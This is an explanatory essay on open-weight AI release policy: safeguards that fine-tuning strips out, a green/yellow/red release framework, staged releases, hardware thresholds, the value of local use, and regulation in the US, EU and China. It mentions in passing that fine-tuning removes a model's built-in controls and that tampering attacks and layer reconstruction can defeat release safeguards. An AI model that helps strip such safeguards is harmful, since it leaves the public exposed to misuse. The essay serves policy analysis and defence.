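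Even for commercial providers, Ansari's readiness ratings depend on the company cooperating and the user lacking great skill or resources. Fine-tuning removes the controls built into a model. Controls on the surrounding platform can survive fine-tuning, but they help only if the model runs on a platform. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person who checked seven of them agreed with five.

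A government could in principle require monitoring to be built into graphics cards. This would let officials obtain records of private conversations, and Ansari warns that monitoring individual requests already raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training does. The requirement would also not cover cards people have already bought.

### Three release zones

Because few controls remain after release, Tse and colleagues want developers to set stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones. A dangerous ability that may be tolerable in a hosted model, if filters and account checks catch most misuse, could be unacceptable in downloadable weights. Developers should also judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. This matters more for larger models, because the difference in dangerous capability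 between versions with and without safeguards grows with size.

The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk, including from altered copies | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Release the weights, with documentation and some monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable with further measures | Release in stages, to approved users only, or through an API during further tests |
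| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

The limits also depend on how well society can protect itself, so a model could move from yellow to green as defences improve. This is sensible but leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. The framework doesn't specify how much stricter the limits for open-weight models should be, and two developers could put the same model in different zones. If a released model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only society's defences can limit the harm.

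Z.ai, which helped write the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good. Vetted security partners first tested the model in a controlled setting. Z.ai then gave more people access, including through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from the company, so it can't show how demanding the evaluations were or what would have made Z.ai stop.

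Releasing a model in stages gives defenders a head start. If security partners learn that the model is good at finding flaws in common software, they can use it to fix some of those flaws before everyone has the model. This benefit ends with the last stage, when the weights become public and as hard to control as any other open weights.

Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to add more stages. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own server, so that nobody else could run the whole model alone. But attackers might reconstruct the missing layers, and messages between the two machines would delay each token. A developer could also tie the model to particular secure hardware or encrypt it. Encryption that lets a model compute on encrypted data currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters. All these methods remove the independence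 that makes local use attractive.

### Should hardware requirements count?

A model that needs a data centre reaches fewer people than one that runs on a laptop, so it seems reasonable for a developer to count that in favour of release. But the hardware requirement will fall, and the developer can't take the weights back.

Compressed versions of an open-weight model often appear within days of its release, and a smaller model with similar abilities can follow within months, as Qwen3.8 27B followed GLM-5.2. Abilities that depend on a lot of factual knowledge may take longer to appear in smaller models.

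Suppose a trillion-parameter model would help beginners with some attack, and a small model with the same ability follows eight months later. The large model's hardware requirement then gives defenders eight months in which few beginners can run such a model privately, but no extra time against groups that rent servers. Releasing the large model may also shorten the delay, because other developers can distil it into a small one.

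Hardware requirements should count only as a delay, and only if defenders can finish something useful in that time, such as fixing known software flaws. They provide no delay for a model that already fits on a gaming graphics card. A cautious developer could assess a larger model as if it would run on such a card within a year, and test a 4-bit copy as well as the original.

### What local use is worth

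Any control that fails on a home computer also fails for harmless users, and many of them prefer to be without it. Running a model locally lets a journalist search leaked documents without revealing their contents to a company, and lets people with poor internet connections use a model they otherwise couldn't.

Researchers, including those working on safety, need the weights for work that an API doesn't allow, such as studying a model's internal calculations. *TamperBench* could compare 21 models only because their developers had published the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study the effects of removing part of the training data. Much of this work could go ahead if developers gave the weights only to approved researchers, but developers would then decide which critics could study their models.

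Security teams can adapt a local model to their own systems and keep using it if a provider changes its prices or rules. Companies and governments outside the United States and China have a similar reason to want weights they can store. Local use makes them less dependent on a few AI firms, though they still need chips from a few manufacturers and new models from developers willing to publish them.

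Tse and colleagues recommend weighing the added risk of an open release against its added benefit. Both should be measured against the same baseline. If a clinic's current local model already summarises records well, a new one adds only its improvement over that model. A release that brings a language or a medical skill to home computers for the first time adds much more. If the developer would otherwise offer the model through an API, research that works just as well that way doesn't count as a benefit of publishing the weights.

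### Where governments and developers stand

In 2024, the NTIA advised the US government to monitor the risks of open-weight models but not to restrict the weights for now. It thought there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and it wanted the government to be ready to act. This advice is harder to follow for local models because officials can't monitor what people do at home, though they could still measure what the best models for ordinary computers can do.

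President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. California's law requires large developers to be open about their safety practices and to report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million.

The EU requires developers whose open models pose a systemic risk to test them (including with simulated attacks), report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. China's national standards committee for cybersecurity asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, explain the risks to people who download a model, and state which uses they prohibit. These measures regulate how developers release weights but don't forbid release.

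Some researchers would go further. Rahman describes a proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international ban on training above 10²⁴ operations and on fine-tuning above 10²³. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3 and any dense 27-billion-parameter model trained on more than about 6 trillion tokens. It would not have covered the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, because the fine-tuning limit is almost 8,000 times the compute that attack used. Seger and colleagues would hold back only highly capable models, at least at first.

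Developers who favour release argue that defenders need the same tools as attackers. Tse and colleagues cite Nvidia, which sells hardware that runs open models, and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab to support the view that these models let defenders respond faster and rely less on a few closed providers. The argument is strongest for computer security, where the same model can help attack a system and help repair it, and weakest for image abuse.

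Much of the disagreement is about what happens if one developer waits. If a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model that runs on the same machines, waiting gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm. If no competitor is close, waiting allows time to build defences. A developer deciding alone has to guess which case applies, and has a commercial reason to believe that a competitor is close.
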